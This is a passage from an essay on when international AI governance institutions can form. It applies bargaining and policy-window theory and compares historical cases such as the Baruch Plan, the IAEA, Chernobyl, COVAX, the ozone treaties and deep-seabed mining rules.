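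The model leaves out some things that could speed up an agreement. It allows only two versions of the deal, and Fearon acknowledges that bargaining theory gives no clear answer once states can propose compromises. In talks among many states, if one government holds out too long, the others may sign without it. This threat works only on states that the agreement can do without, and an agreement to limit frontier AI would need both the United States and China.

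The model also assumes that the victim of cheating can retaliate. If a few months of secret racing gave a state a decisive lead, its rival might no longer be able to punish it. Fearon notes this problem in civil wars, where a faction that seizes the state can permanently weaken its opponents. Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* examines bargaining between parties whose relative strength is about to change. The more the side that expects to weaken cares about the future, the more reason it has to choose conflict. A state that thinks it will soon fall behind in AI may therefore refuse a limit, though its reason would be the opposite of Dulles's.

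### Policy windows and early designs

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why governments suddenly act on proposals they have ignored for years. It describes three mostly separate streams: officials come to see some condition as a problem, specialists work out proposals, and the political mood changes. A policy window opens when the three streams meet, which usually requires someone with a favourite proposal to bring them together. The window closes when attention moves elsewhere, when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, or when nobody has a workable proposal ready.

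Kingdon studied policymaking in Washington, but an AI treaty would need windows to open in several capitals at once, and a scare that alarms one government may leave another unmoved or pleased. Some windows open on a schedule, such as the UN's 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, but a scheduled date does not guarantee concessions. In the Kennedy Round of trade negotiations in the 1960s, Fearon reports, governments made the decisive concessions only just before the American president's authority to negotiate expired. That congressional deadline worked because the negotiators could not move it, whereas the deadlines they set for themselves had largely failed.

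Institutions that governments create during a window of opportunity may last much longer than the conditions that opened it. Political scientists call this path dependence. Institutions become harder to change as staff learn the existing rules and members adapt their laws to them. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995) cites the world trade agreement GATT, which the United States led in creating in the 1940s and which survived the decline of American economic dominance.

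A hurried design can therefore do damage for decades, but a lasting institution can still change its rules. Levy and colleagues describe environmental agreements that began with badly inadequate rules, which members strengthened as knowledge improved. They expect institutions with a procedure for revising their own rules to learn, and those without one to be brittle when circumstances change. So in a crisis, getting the revision procedure right may matter more than getting the first rules right.

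Durable institutions are also harder to found, because states bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for longer. An expiry date should help. Suppose the terms in the race above lasted only five years and didn't influence the next negotiation. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, winning would be worth about 4 instead of 10, and the average standoff would shrink from a year to about five months. But the states might face another standoff at every renewal, and a state that expected no renewal would have more reason to cheat near the end.

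### Leicht's case for reacting

Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thinks states are very unlikely to agree on meaningful *a priori* AI governance, which means building institutions before companies develop and deploy very powerful systems. He wants people who work on international governance to move most of their effort to *a posteriori* governance, which responds to what those systems have done.

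He argues that the United States has little to gain from a treaty, because it can regulate its own companies without help and mostly wants concessions from other countries on other subjects. He thinks a Chinese initiative without equal American support would probably fail, because states that depend on American chips and models would fear displeasing Washington, and that smaller powers have little leverage. Verification would also require the United States and China to reveal information about strategically important models to outsiders they do not trust.

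On timing, Leicht argues that governments disagree about how important AI is, and that each will change its mind several times during the years a treaty takes to negotiate. He cites the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law on what seemed a marginal issue. Once AI became politically important, senior politicians reopened compromises their officials had already reached, and the law almost failed. An international agreement whose negotiations began with deepfakes and ended with military power would be even less stable.

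He expects narrow deals at crisis summits instead. These might follow an AI-assisted attack, the spread of a dangerous system to rogue actors, or a race that had become too expensive for the countries leading it. His model for the last is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which the powers signed once Britain could no longer afford the competition and the United States had little need for more ships. To prepare, he recommends that specialists write short proposals that ministers can adopt in parts during late-night negotiations, and that more governments learn enough about AI to respond sensibly.

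Leicht wrote before China and its partners founded WAICO, which has attracted members without American support. But WAICO has no inspectors or G7 members, so its growth does not refute his argument about limits on frontier AI. The dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 is also weak evidence against him, because he expected Washington to prefer bilateral deals.

He says little about China's motives because he does not claim to be an expert on the country. Lee argues that Beijing has its own strong reasons to control AI, since a system that hacked state institutions or spread disorder would threaten political stability. He cites China's latest AI safety framework as a sign that it takes the risk seriously. This makes cooperation more plausible, but Leicht's point about the United States also applies to China. A government that fears its own companies' systems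 can regulate them at home. It needs a treaty only if the danger can come from abroad, for example because anyone can copy a model or because an AI agent can attack computers in other countries.

Experience supports Leicht's claim that diplomacy is slow. Levy and colleagues write that it is "not uncommon" for states to take two decades or more to agree on a regime. But his argument that priorities change is strongest against a treaty that fixes detailed rules. It is weaker against a small body that develops methods and can revise its rules, because members do not have to settle in advance which danger will matter most. It hardly applies to institutions that share AI's benefits, because states can want training or computing power without feeling threatened. The obstacle there is usually agreeing on who will pay.

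### What governments cannot improvise

A crisis may make leaders willing to sign an agreement without giving them any way to check compliance. Fearon's model implies that states will not bargain seriously if they expect an agreement to be impossible to monitor. Instead, they will discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all. He points out that satellite reconnaissance, which developed in the early 1960s, made it possible for the United States and the Soviet Union to bargain over missiles in the SALT I talks, which produced a treaty in 1972. Leaders could not have developed those satellites quickly once they decided to negotiate.

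For AI, the equivalent would include ways to confirm what a computing centre is being used for and to test a model without exposing its weights. It would also include people trained to do this work, whom AI companies would like to hire too. Leicht accepts that researchers have made real progress on verification techniques but doubts that suspicious governments will trust these techniques. Soviet leaders had the same doubts about inspectors. Nikita Khrushchev told an American envoy that "you can't stop the mouse from going for the cheese," meaning that inspectors would spy.

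Satellites got around this objection because neither side had to let the other onto its territory. That is a reason to begin work on AI verification early and to look for methods that reveal as little as possible. But verification tools are not enough. Fearon thinks monitoring was the smaller obstacle in the 1950s, when senior American officials preferred an arms race to any agreement they thought they could get. Leicht is probably right that verification techniques will not make states willing to use them, but his strategy of reacting quickly depends on the techniques being ready.

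### Does major change require a crisis?

Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect*, makes a broader claim than Leicht's, that "major change in the institutions of global order requires crisis". He argues that the League of Nations would not have existed without the First World War, nor the United Nations without the Second, and he traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. He does not think crises are sufficient, because governments still struggle to act on climate change, a slow-moving crisis with a fairly clear scientific consensus.

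The claim is hard to test without first defining what counts as a crisis. Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, twelve years after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and if a gap that long is allowed, almost any institution will have followed a crisis. Looking only at existing institutions also leaves out the crises that produced none, so a fair test would count those crises as well as the heavier institutions that governments created in calm periods.

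Levy and colleagues offer some evidence against the claim. They conclude that states reach agreement by several routes and that searching for a single necessary condition is likely to be fruitless. One of their examples, the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution, owed much to the Soviet Union's wish to appear cooperative during a period of better East-West relations, and it later had a considerable effect on some of its members. Chesterman could reply that a pollution convention is not a major change in the global order. But governments might not see a small AI inspectorate as a major change either, in which case they could create one without waiting for a disaster.

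A crisis can also stop negotiations. The outbreak of war in 1914 interrupted talks on governing the Arctic islands of Svalbard, and the agreement that states reached in 1920 differed radically from the earlier proposals.

### When the window would open

Together, these theories suggest that the best chance of a heavier institution would come after an event that frightened both Washington and Beijing while neither was confident of winning the AI race. A near miss might work better than a catastrophe, since governments could still retaliate against cheating and would have less reason to look for someone to punish. An event that hurt only one of them, or showed that one was far ahead, would help much less. Regional bodies and institutions that share benefits could start earlier, because they do not need the consent of both powers.

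None of the theories predicts how many months such a window would last. It could close if the public lost interest or one side pulled ahead. Slow negotiations would use it up, and negotiations would be slowest over permanent terms that clearly favoured one side. If ministers had six months and an inspectorate took two years to build, they could sign a treaty and provide the money, but they would have to rely on existing inspection methods and staff.

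The proposals would be the easiest to prepare, because a few specialists could write them without anyone's permission. The founding text would need a way to change the rules later, since its drafters would be working in a hurry. Inspection methods would take longest, because researchers must test them on the companies and governments they are meant to check, when neither has a pressing reason to help.

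## Historical cases: institutions built after the technology or after a disaster

Most of the bodies that serve as models for an international AI institution were created after the technology they deal with, and several were created after a disaster. Their histories show roughly how long governments took to act and what they already had to work with when they did. States can wait for a crisis and negotiate afterwards if a crisis can create an institution from nothing, but somebody has to start the work beforehand if a crisis only speeds up what is already under way.

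### From first harm to binding power

| Case | First use | First serious harm | First institution | First binding power | From harm to binding power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1945, Hiroshima | 1957, IAEA | 1970, Non-Proliferation Treaty in force | 25 years |
| Nuclear power stations | 1954 | 1986, Chernobyl | 1957, IAEA | 1986, notification convention in force | 6 months |
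| Aircraft | 1903 | 1914, bombing of cities | 1919, air navigation convention | 1922, convention in force | 8 years |
| Oil supply | – | 1973, embargo | 1974, International Energy Agency | 1976, agreement in force | About 2 years |
| Money laundering | – | No single date | 1989, Financial Action Task Force | None; public list of countries from 2000 | – |
| International banking | – | 1997, Asian crisis | 1999, Financial Stability Forum | None | – |
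| Covid-19 vaccines | 2020 | 2020, pandemic | 2020, COVAX | None | – |

These dates depend on definitions. "First use" means use outside a laboratory. "Serious harm" means an event that killed many people or did heavy economic damage, and that other governments knew about at the time. An institution dates from the year states founded it or signed its treaty, and its binding power dates from the year a legal duty on its members took full effect. A commission that only negotiates does not count as an institution.

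Different choices of event or date would change the lags a good deal. In 1957 an explosion at Kyshtym, a Soviet plant that made material for bombs, contaminated a large region, but the Soviet government kept it secret. If the second row covered military as well as civilian plants and counted Kyshtym as the first serious harm, its lag would grow from six months to 29 years. The oil agreement's lag would fall to about a year if it were measured to November 1974, when the agreement began to apply provisionally. The table does suggest that governments moved fastest where an organisation already existed. The IAEA was 29 years old when Chernobyl exploded, and the oil importers already worked together in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

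### The Baruch Plan

The longest lag was for nuclear weapons, even though proposals to control them came early. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr warned Churchill and Roosevelt about a nuclear arms race in 1944, a year before the first test. Within months of Hiroshima, international control became official American policy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the proposals that followed, several of which went far beyond anything governments now discuss for AI.

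The most detailed of the early plans for international control of atomic energy was the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped to write. The report argued that inspection alone would not be enough, and proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be far ahead if the arrangement collapsed.

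Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as negotiator, presented a harsher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He added penalties for violators that no member of the Security Council could veto. His plan would start with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at the end. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. On 30 December the commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, as Kihss reported in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (1946). But the plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it was a "dead letter by early 1947", according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International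 Control*.

One obstacle was the order of the steps in Baruch's plan. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, observed that the Soviet Union could bargain only with what Washington did not know, namely how far Soviet research had progressed and how much uranium the country had. The plan required Moscow to disclose both before the United States gave up anything comparable.

Inspection was another problem. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any system could have given Washington enough information about the Soviet programme without Stalin seeing it as a threat to his state's survival, since a list of atomic plants could also be used to plan an attack on them.

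The Soviet and American governments also had little desire for an agreement. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. American officials valued their bombs as a counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe, and they expected to keep their lead for years. One American war plan assumed the monopoly would probably last until 1956, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

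According to Soviet cables, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov suggested in November 1946 adding permanent international control and inspection bodies to the Soviet position, and Stalin approved. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes the cables, interprets this as an attempt to make the Soviet alternative look coherent and to deny the United States any political gain from its atomic monopoly, rather than as a missed chance for agreement.

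Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several separate causes and removing one would not have saved the plan. American policymaking was muddled. Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and soon regretted it. But Zaidi and Dafoe think a better-run process would probably have failed too. The theory of the veil of uncertainty would also predict failure, because everybody in 1946 knew which state had the bomb.

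The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959, and Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by 1964. The failure to agree in 1946 is responsible only for the part of this arms race that an agreement would have prevented, and there seems to have been no agreement at the time that both sides would have signed and kept.

The early design also contained a technical mistake. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed that the authority supply national power stations with "denatured" material that nobody could use in a weapon. Scientists at the time wrongly believed this was possible. An authority founded in 1946 would have distributed dangerous material believing it was safe, and its members would have had to find the mistake and agree to correct it.

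The nuclear comparison has limits. Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies lead in AI, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to verify. They also treat the episode as a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed. The reasons the Baruch Plan failed are therefore more useful than the fact that it failed. An American proposal that China reveal the size and location of its computing centres before the United States made any concessions would repeat Baruch's ordering almost exactly.

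### How a weak agency became an inspectorate

In December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a gentler approach, in which an agency would hold nuclear material contributed by the great powers and put it to peaceful use. He said one attraction was that states could begin without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that came with worldwide inspection.

The uranium bank that Eisenhower proposed never worked. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and promised to match whatever others gave, but Britain pledged only 20 kilograms and the Soviet Union 50. When the IAEA opened in 1957, none of the four main tasks Eisenhower had in mind for it was likely to be carried out soon, according to Fischer's *Looking back*. His *History of the IAEA* says the agency remained essentially irrelevant to the arms race for nearly forty years.

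The atomic bombings of 1945 only partly explain the founding of the IAEA, which Chesterman traces to Hiroshima. They made international control seem urgent, but the attempt to establish it failed. By 1953, however, other countries were learning to make bombs and reactors despite a strict American secrecy law of 1946. Fischer describes a choice between trying to stop the leaks and leading the spread of the technology under some kind of control. The resulting agency could send inspectors to states that accepted its help, which gave it modest power over those states.

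In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union began to worry about nuclear weapons spreading to other countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, the five states that had already tested a nuclear weapon could keep their arsenals. Every other member gave up the right to acquire such weapons and had to accept inspection of its nuclear material by the IAEA, which already existed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, reports an argument by Boudreaux and others that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread.

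The delay between 1946 and 1968 was partly the time it took for American and Soviet interests to converge, which better drafting could not have shortened. When they did converge, negotiators could assign the inspections required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency had been weak when it was founded in 1957, but it already had staff, rules and some experience. The treaty therefore benefited from the agency's earlier founding, though it would be too generous to say that Eisenhower planned this.

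Its inspectors checked only the material that a state declared. Iraq, which had joined the treaty, passed its inspections while running a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. They discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, when the Security Council gave them much wider access.

The agency could take some corrective steps under its existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority. In May 1997, its Board approved a model protocol under which a state gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places it has not declared and take environmental samples. These wider powers apply only to states that individually accept the protocol.

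In this case, stronger powers took about six years to follow the shock, even though the institution, the inspectors and the evidence of failure already existed. The delay did less harm than it might have, because the war interrupted Iraq's programme before it had a bomb. An AI inspectorate that looked only at declared training runs would likewise miss undeclared ones, and it could not rely on a war to reveal them.

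Fischer doubts that controls decided whether a country built a bomb. He thinks the choice depended mainly on how secure the country felt. If he is right, we can learn less about inspection from the treaty's record than its admirers suppose.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. Nobody was physically injured, but the accident showed that a country with fewer resources than the United States would urgently need outside help in a similar accident. The IAEA's director general, Sigvard Eklund, recommended two binding conventions, one on prompt notice of accidents and the other on mutual assistance. The agency's Board rejected them because it thought clear guidelines would be enough, and the agency had written those guidelines by 1984.

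On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The rest of the world learned of it two days later. On 21 May the IAEA's Board decided to have government experts draft the agreements it had earlier declined, according to the agency's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's members adopted both conventions at a special session on 26 September, five months after the explosion. The convention on notification took effect on 27 October, thirty days after three states had consented to it, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

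The guidelines already covered which events a country should report, how governments should exchange information and how they should arrange emergency help. The experts still had to turn this advice into duties, but they did not have to start from scratch.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the think tank Chatham House, argue that crises speed up existing channels for cooperation and "rarely create them from scratch". Chernobyl fits their argument well. They are less convincing when they blame the earlier deadlock on the Cold War, because governments on the same side also disliked giving an international body more of a say. At the Board's first meeting after Three Mile Island, according to Fischer, France, West Germany, Canada and Britain stressed that national authorities were ultimately responsible for nuclear safety.

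States accepted fairly light obligations in 1986. If an accident may send significant radiation across a border, the state must report the accident's time, place and nature to the IAEA and the countries affected. The convention sets no rules for building or running reactors. The IAEA's Board had decided in 1974 that its safety codes would be recommendations, and in the 1980s it again rejected mandatory rules. A binding convention on nuclear safety came only in 1994, and it relies on members reviewing one another's reports. When experts began work on it in 1992, they left out the IAEA's detailed codes because they feared locking in standards that would need to change.

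Without the seven-year gap between Eklund's proposal and the notification convention, neighbouring countries might have been warned up to two days earlier, assuming that the Soviet government would have honoured the convention. The delay did not cause the explosion, which Fischer blames on a flawed reactor design, operators who broke their own rules and a poor safety culture across the Soviet industry. The industry's authorities had known about the design's weaknesses from accidents in 1975 and 1982.

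Most of the harm from the 1986 Chernobyl accident fell on the Soviet Union's own citizens, whom Moscow could have warned without a treaty. Radiation sickness killed 28 people within three months, and about 116,000 had to leave their homes that year. By 1996, doctors had found about 800 cases of thyroid cancer among people who were children at the time of the accident. Binding safety rules might have prevented some of this harm, but they were the measure governments least wanted to accept, both before the accident and for years after it.

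### Aviation before and after two wars

Governments first tried to write common rules for aircraft at a conference in Paris in 1910. It ended without a treaty, mainly because they could not agree on how far a state could exclude foreign aircraft. The First World War settled the question, because after four years of air raids and reconnaissance flights, every government wanted control of its own skies. In 1919, delegates in Paris signed a convention that recognized each state's control of its airspace and created a commission whose amendments to the technical rules bound its members.

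The topic, many of the arguments and a good deal of the draft text for this institution dated from 1910. The war then removed the main disagreement and brought the governments together. The rules came sixteen years after the first powered flight, but the delay seems to have done civil aviation little harm. Airlines were only just starting, and the first daily international passenger service, between London and Paris, began in August 1919.

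In 1944 governments met in Chicago to replace the 1919 convention, which the United States had signed but never ratified. The Second World War had produced aircraft that could carry passengers across oceans, and delegates expected civil flying to boom after the war. They were preparing for that growth more than reacting to a particular disaster. Their agreement created the International Civil Aviation Organization, which began work in 1947 and still sets standards for the industry.

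Neither convention limited bombers. Between the wars, campaigners and some governments proposed putting aviation under international control to prevent the bombing of cities. Those proposals failed, and Zaidi and Dafoe regard them as the next best comparison to the early attempts to control the atomic bomb. States therefore created a lasting body for the part of aviation where they gained from common rules, but not for the part that gave them a military advantage. The equivalent for AI might be an early agreement on technical standards and no agreement on military systems.

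### Oil, dirty money and banks

A former chief of staff of the OECD writes in IPS Journal that "governments know how to move quickly when they want," and cites the International Energy Agency and the Financial Action Task Force as examples.

Arab producers imposed an oil embargo in October 1973. Prices roughly quadrupled within months, and importing countries competed for supplies. In November 1974, a group of importers responded by founding the International Energy Agency inside the OECD. They promised to keep emergency stocks and to share oil if supplies fell by 7 per cent, an early example of a numerical trigger in a founding treaty. Members have since released stocks together several times, but they have never used the sharing formula.

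Here the crisis produced new standing obligations as well as speeding up cooperation. The OECD already had an oil committee, and European members had shared supplies after the Suez crisis of 1956. The founders had an easier task than an AI inspectorate would face, because they all bought oil, feared the same shortage, and did not need the producers' consent.

The leaders of the G7 created the Financial Action Task Force at their Paris summit in July 1989, amid growing concern about drug profits rather than after any single disaster. A UN convention of the previous year had already required its members to make laundering those profits a crime. The task force had no treaty of its own, and it produced forty recommendations within a year. This case suggests that leaders can found a body quickly if it starts small and their officials agree on the problem it should address. The task force did not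 put public pressure on countries that had never joined until 2000, eleven years after its founding, when it published its first list of uncooperative countries.

Banking shows that a lightweight institution may do little before a crisis. The G7 set up the Financial Stability Forum in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, so that regulators could share information about risks to the financial system. It had been meeting for nine years when the American bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Less than seven months later, G20 leaders turned it into the Financial Stability Board, with more members and a broader mandate.

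Wilkinson and colleagues offer this as evidence that a crisis does most to strengthen institutions that already exist. They point out that all the major economies faced failing banks and frozen credit at once, which gave them similar reasons to cooperate. Regulators have since scored the largest banks by their importance to the financial system, and a bank that passes a set threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital. But the Board still cannot compel anyone, and national authorities apply the rules. The crisis also hurt poorer countries that had little influence over the reforms.

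The Financial Stability Forum was quickly converted into the Financial Stability Board because it already existed. This doesn't show that the Forum was worth having for its own sake, since its members shared information for nine years without preventing the crash. Anyone defending today's AI bodies would have to argue either that they reduce danger now or that they will be useful later, and the Forum's history supports only the second argument.

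### COVAX and the cost of starting in an emergency

COVAX, a scheme to share Covid-19 vaccines between rich and poor countries, shows what can happen when a benefit-sharing body is set up during the emergency. The vaccine fund Gavi, the World Health Organization and CEPI, which funds research on vaccines against epidemics, launched it in April 2020. They planned to pool countries' money, order from several manufacturers and begin by supplying every participating country with enough doses for a fifth of its population.

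COVAX aimed to deliver 2 billion vaccine doses by the end of 2021. It delivered its billionth in mid-January 2022, so it had delivered less than half its target by the deadline. When it closed at the end of 2023, it had delivered almost 2 billion doses to 146 countries and territories.

COVAX was created eight months before the first approved vaccine reached the public, which was early by the usual measure but late compared with the governments it was bidding against. Britain and the United States began signing contracts with manufacturers in May 2020, while COVAX was still looking for money. Its first delivery reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain had started vaccinating. A month later, as infections rose at home, India restricted exports from the manufacturer COVAX relied on most.

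COVAX was created during the emergency, but it was built from existing organizations. Gavi had two decades of experience in buying vaccines and getting them to poor countries, and COVAX could hardly have started so fast without it. But the founders lacked a standing fund large enough to place orders in the first weeks, and they had no means of stopping governments from blocking exports.

The delay left poor countries more than a billion doses short of the plan when vaccines were scarcest. Nobody can convert that shortfall directly into deaths, since some countries also struggled to distribute the doses they received. Wilkinson and colleagues cite estimates of 19.2 million to 36.3 million excess deaths worldwide from the pandemic, but those include deaths before any vaccine existed and deaths in countries with plenty of doses.

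An institution that tried to buy computing power for poorer countries during a chip shortage would join a similar queue, behind buyers with more money. This is a reason to set up the fund and the purchasing arrangements early. The case for doing so is stronger than the case for founding an inspectorate early, because the usefulness of a fund and purchasing arrangements depends less on knowing exactly what AI will be able to do.

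### Disasters that produced no institution

Like Chesterman's examples, these cases all ended in an institution, so they cannot show whether preparation makes one more likely. Suppose that ten disasters out of a hundred led to new international bodies, and that officials had a draft ready in all hundred cases. The drafts would not explain why those ten disasters led to new bodies and the other ninety did not, but they would look decisive to someone who studied only the ten.

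Some major accidents led to no new international institution. The 1957 nuclear accident at Kyshtym, in the Soviet Union, produced no international response because hardly anyone abroad knew about it. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, but governments created no international inspectorate for chemical plants. A labour convention on major industrial accidents followed in 1993, but it leaves inspection to each country.

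The WannaCry attack of May 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain strengthened its national arrangements, but little changed internationally. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an international body with jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism. They may be right, but governments may simply have felt no need for a new institution, since a researcher stopped the attack the same day by registering a domain name and Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier.

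Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are the most useful pair to compare, because the same agency considered much the same two conventions after each. It refused them after Three Mile Island, which injured nobody, and adopted them after Chernobyl, which sent radiation across Europe. The obvious explanation is that Chernobyl was more severe, but by 1986 the agency also had guidelines to work from that it had lacked in 1979, and the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

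The 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima in Japan suggests that having a treaty and an institution in place is not enough to secure stronger binding rules after a disaster. The IAEA and the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety already existed. After the accident, Switzerland proposed amending the convention to require safety improvements at existing plants as well as new ones. In 2015 the convention's members failed to agree on the amendment and adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

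## Historical cases: institutions built before the technology matured

Governments have sometimes written rules early, and the results show the possible drawbacks. An agreement can come before the technology is in use or before the evidence of harm is conclusive. Governments wrote rules for deep-seabed mining, an industry that still does not exist. They began signing the ozone treaties before anyone had proved that the chemicals covered did harm, although those chemicals had been on sale for half a century.

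### Ozone: a light agreement that grew

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where radiation breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields living things from much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the theory.

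The Vienna Convention, which governments signed in March 1985, did not limit any chemicals. According to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, it committed its members to research, cooperation and monitoring. These are roughly the functions of today's AI bodies. But the conference also passed a resolution that authorised the UN's environment programme to reopen negotiations and aim for a binding protocol by 1987. European industry opposed it.

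Two months later, British scientists published measurements showing that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 per cent since the 1960s. A United Nations handbook (2018) presents the discoveries about ozone as prompting both treaties, but the Convention came before this paper. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, members agreed to cut their production and consumption of the main CFCs in steps to half the 1986 level (EUR-Lex, *Montreal Protocol*).

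The case for these cuts still rested on unproven theory, as Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). Thirty years of measurements had shown no meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes. At existing levels of emissions, the models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes.

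Benedick has an interest in presenting his treaty as an act of foresight. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* reports that attempts to regulate CFCs made little headway until the ozone hole was discovered. Both accounts may be partly right. Governments had set the 1987 target before they knew about the hole, but the news probably made them more willing to meet it. The Convention is therefore a clearer example of states acting before a shock than the Protocol is.

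Proof came in March 1988, when an international panel reported that ozone had declined over the populated parts of the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were responsible. The models behind the Protocol had underestimated the damage. Benedick reports that chlorine over Antarctica had risen to more than three times its natural level before it visibly affected ozone, which then collapsed. A trigger based on measured ozone loss would have fired late, and CFCs stay in the air for decades after emissions stop.

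### Tightening the limits without a new treaty

Halving CFCs was not enough, but the Protocol had given its members a quick way to tighten the limits on any chemical it already covered. Members must receive a proposal at least six months before they meet, and they try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, according to the text published by METI, Japan's economy ministry. Since 1990 the rules have also required separate majorities of the developing countries and of the other members voting.

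According to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, a decision to adjust the protocol binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice. No parliament has to ratify the change.

At a meeting in London in June 1990, members of the Montreal Protocol used its faster adjustment procedure to tighten the limits on chemicals already in the treaty. The new limits took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The members also added new chemicals, but this required an ordinary amendment, which took more than two years to come into force and bound only the states that ratified it.

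UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings. The first replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and the second brought the date forward to 1996 for richer countries. With its amendments, the treaty grew from covering 8 chemicals to more than 90.

Expert panels gave members of the Montreal Protocol grounds for each change. The Protocol requires an assessment at least every four years, covering the state of the atmosphere, technology and costs. Engineers from industry took part, so governments also learned which uses of CFCs already had substitutes. The first assessment, in 1989, found the 1987 limits inadequate, and the second, in 1991, found that a faster phase-out was possible.

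Many substitutes for CFCs did not exist in 1987, and European governments had argued that alternatives were unavailable or too expensive. The limits helped create a market for substitutes. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could hope to sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest, announced within weeks of the 1988 report that it would stop making CFCs.

A worldwide limit depended partly on sharing benefits with poorer countries, which needed a different inducement to join. Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." In 1990 the members created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change, and China and India joined within two years.

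The Montreal Protocol has never had an inspectorate. Governments report their own figures, but outsiders can check them by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising when they should have been falling, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then dropped. An AI treaty could not rely on the same check, because sampling the atmosphere cannot reveal a secret training run.

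### The seabed: rules for an industry that did not arrive

Lumps of manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt, many the size of a potato, lie on the floor of the deep Pacific. In 1965 the mining engineer John Mero predicted that companies would be collecting them within twenty years. *Deep-ocean polymetallic nodules as a resource for critical materials* recounts that consortia formed in the United States, Canada, Japan and several European countries, and a pilot operation in 1978 confirmed that extraction was possible.

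Governments negotiated rules for seabed mining from 1973 to 1982 as part of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Newly independent countries lacked the money and machines for it, and they wanted a system that would share the proceeds and the technology, according to the Environment & Society Portal. The Convention provided for an International Seabed Authority with its own mining company, the Enterprise. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine, and private companies could be required to sell it their technology. Limits on production would protect countries that mined the same metals on land.

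By 1982 the deep-sea mining industry was fading. Ole Sparenberg, a historian at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, says that mining had proved harder and more expensive than expected, while the feared metal shortages had not appeared. The Environment & Society Portal adds legal uncertainty as a cause. If so, the dispute over the rules helped suppress the industry they were meant to govern, but it was probably a secondary cause, because low metal prices would have made the mines unattractive under any rules.

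The United States refused to sign the Convention, and most other industrial states delayed ratification. In 1990 the UN Secretary-General began talks to fix the seabed rules. He noted that commercial mining "had receded into the next century", according to the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI*. Progress was slow until November 1993, when the Convention received its sixtieth ratification, which meant it would take effect a year later whether or not the rules had been fixed. Negotiators now faced a deadline they could not easily move, as they had in the Kennedy Round.

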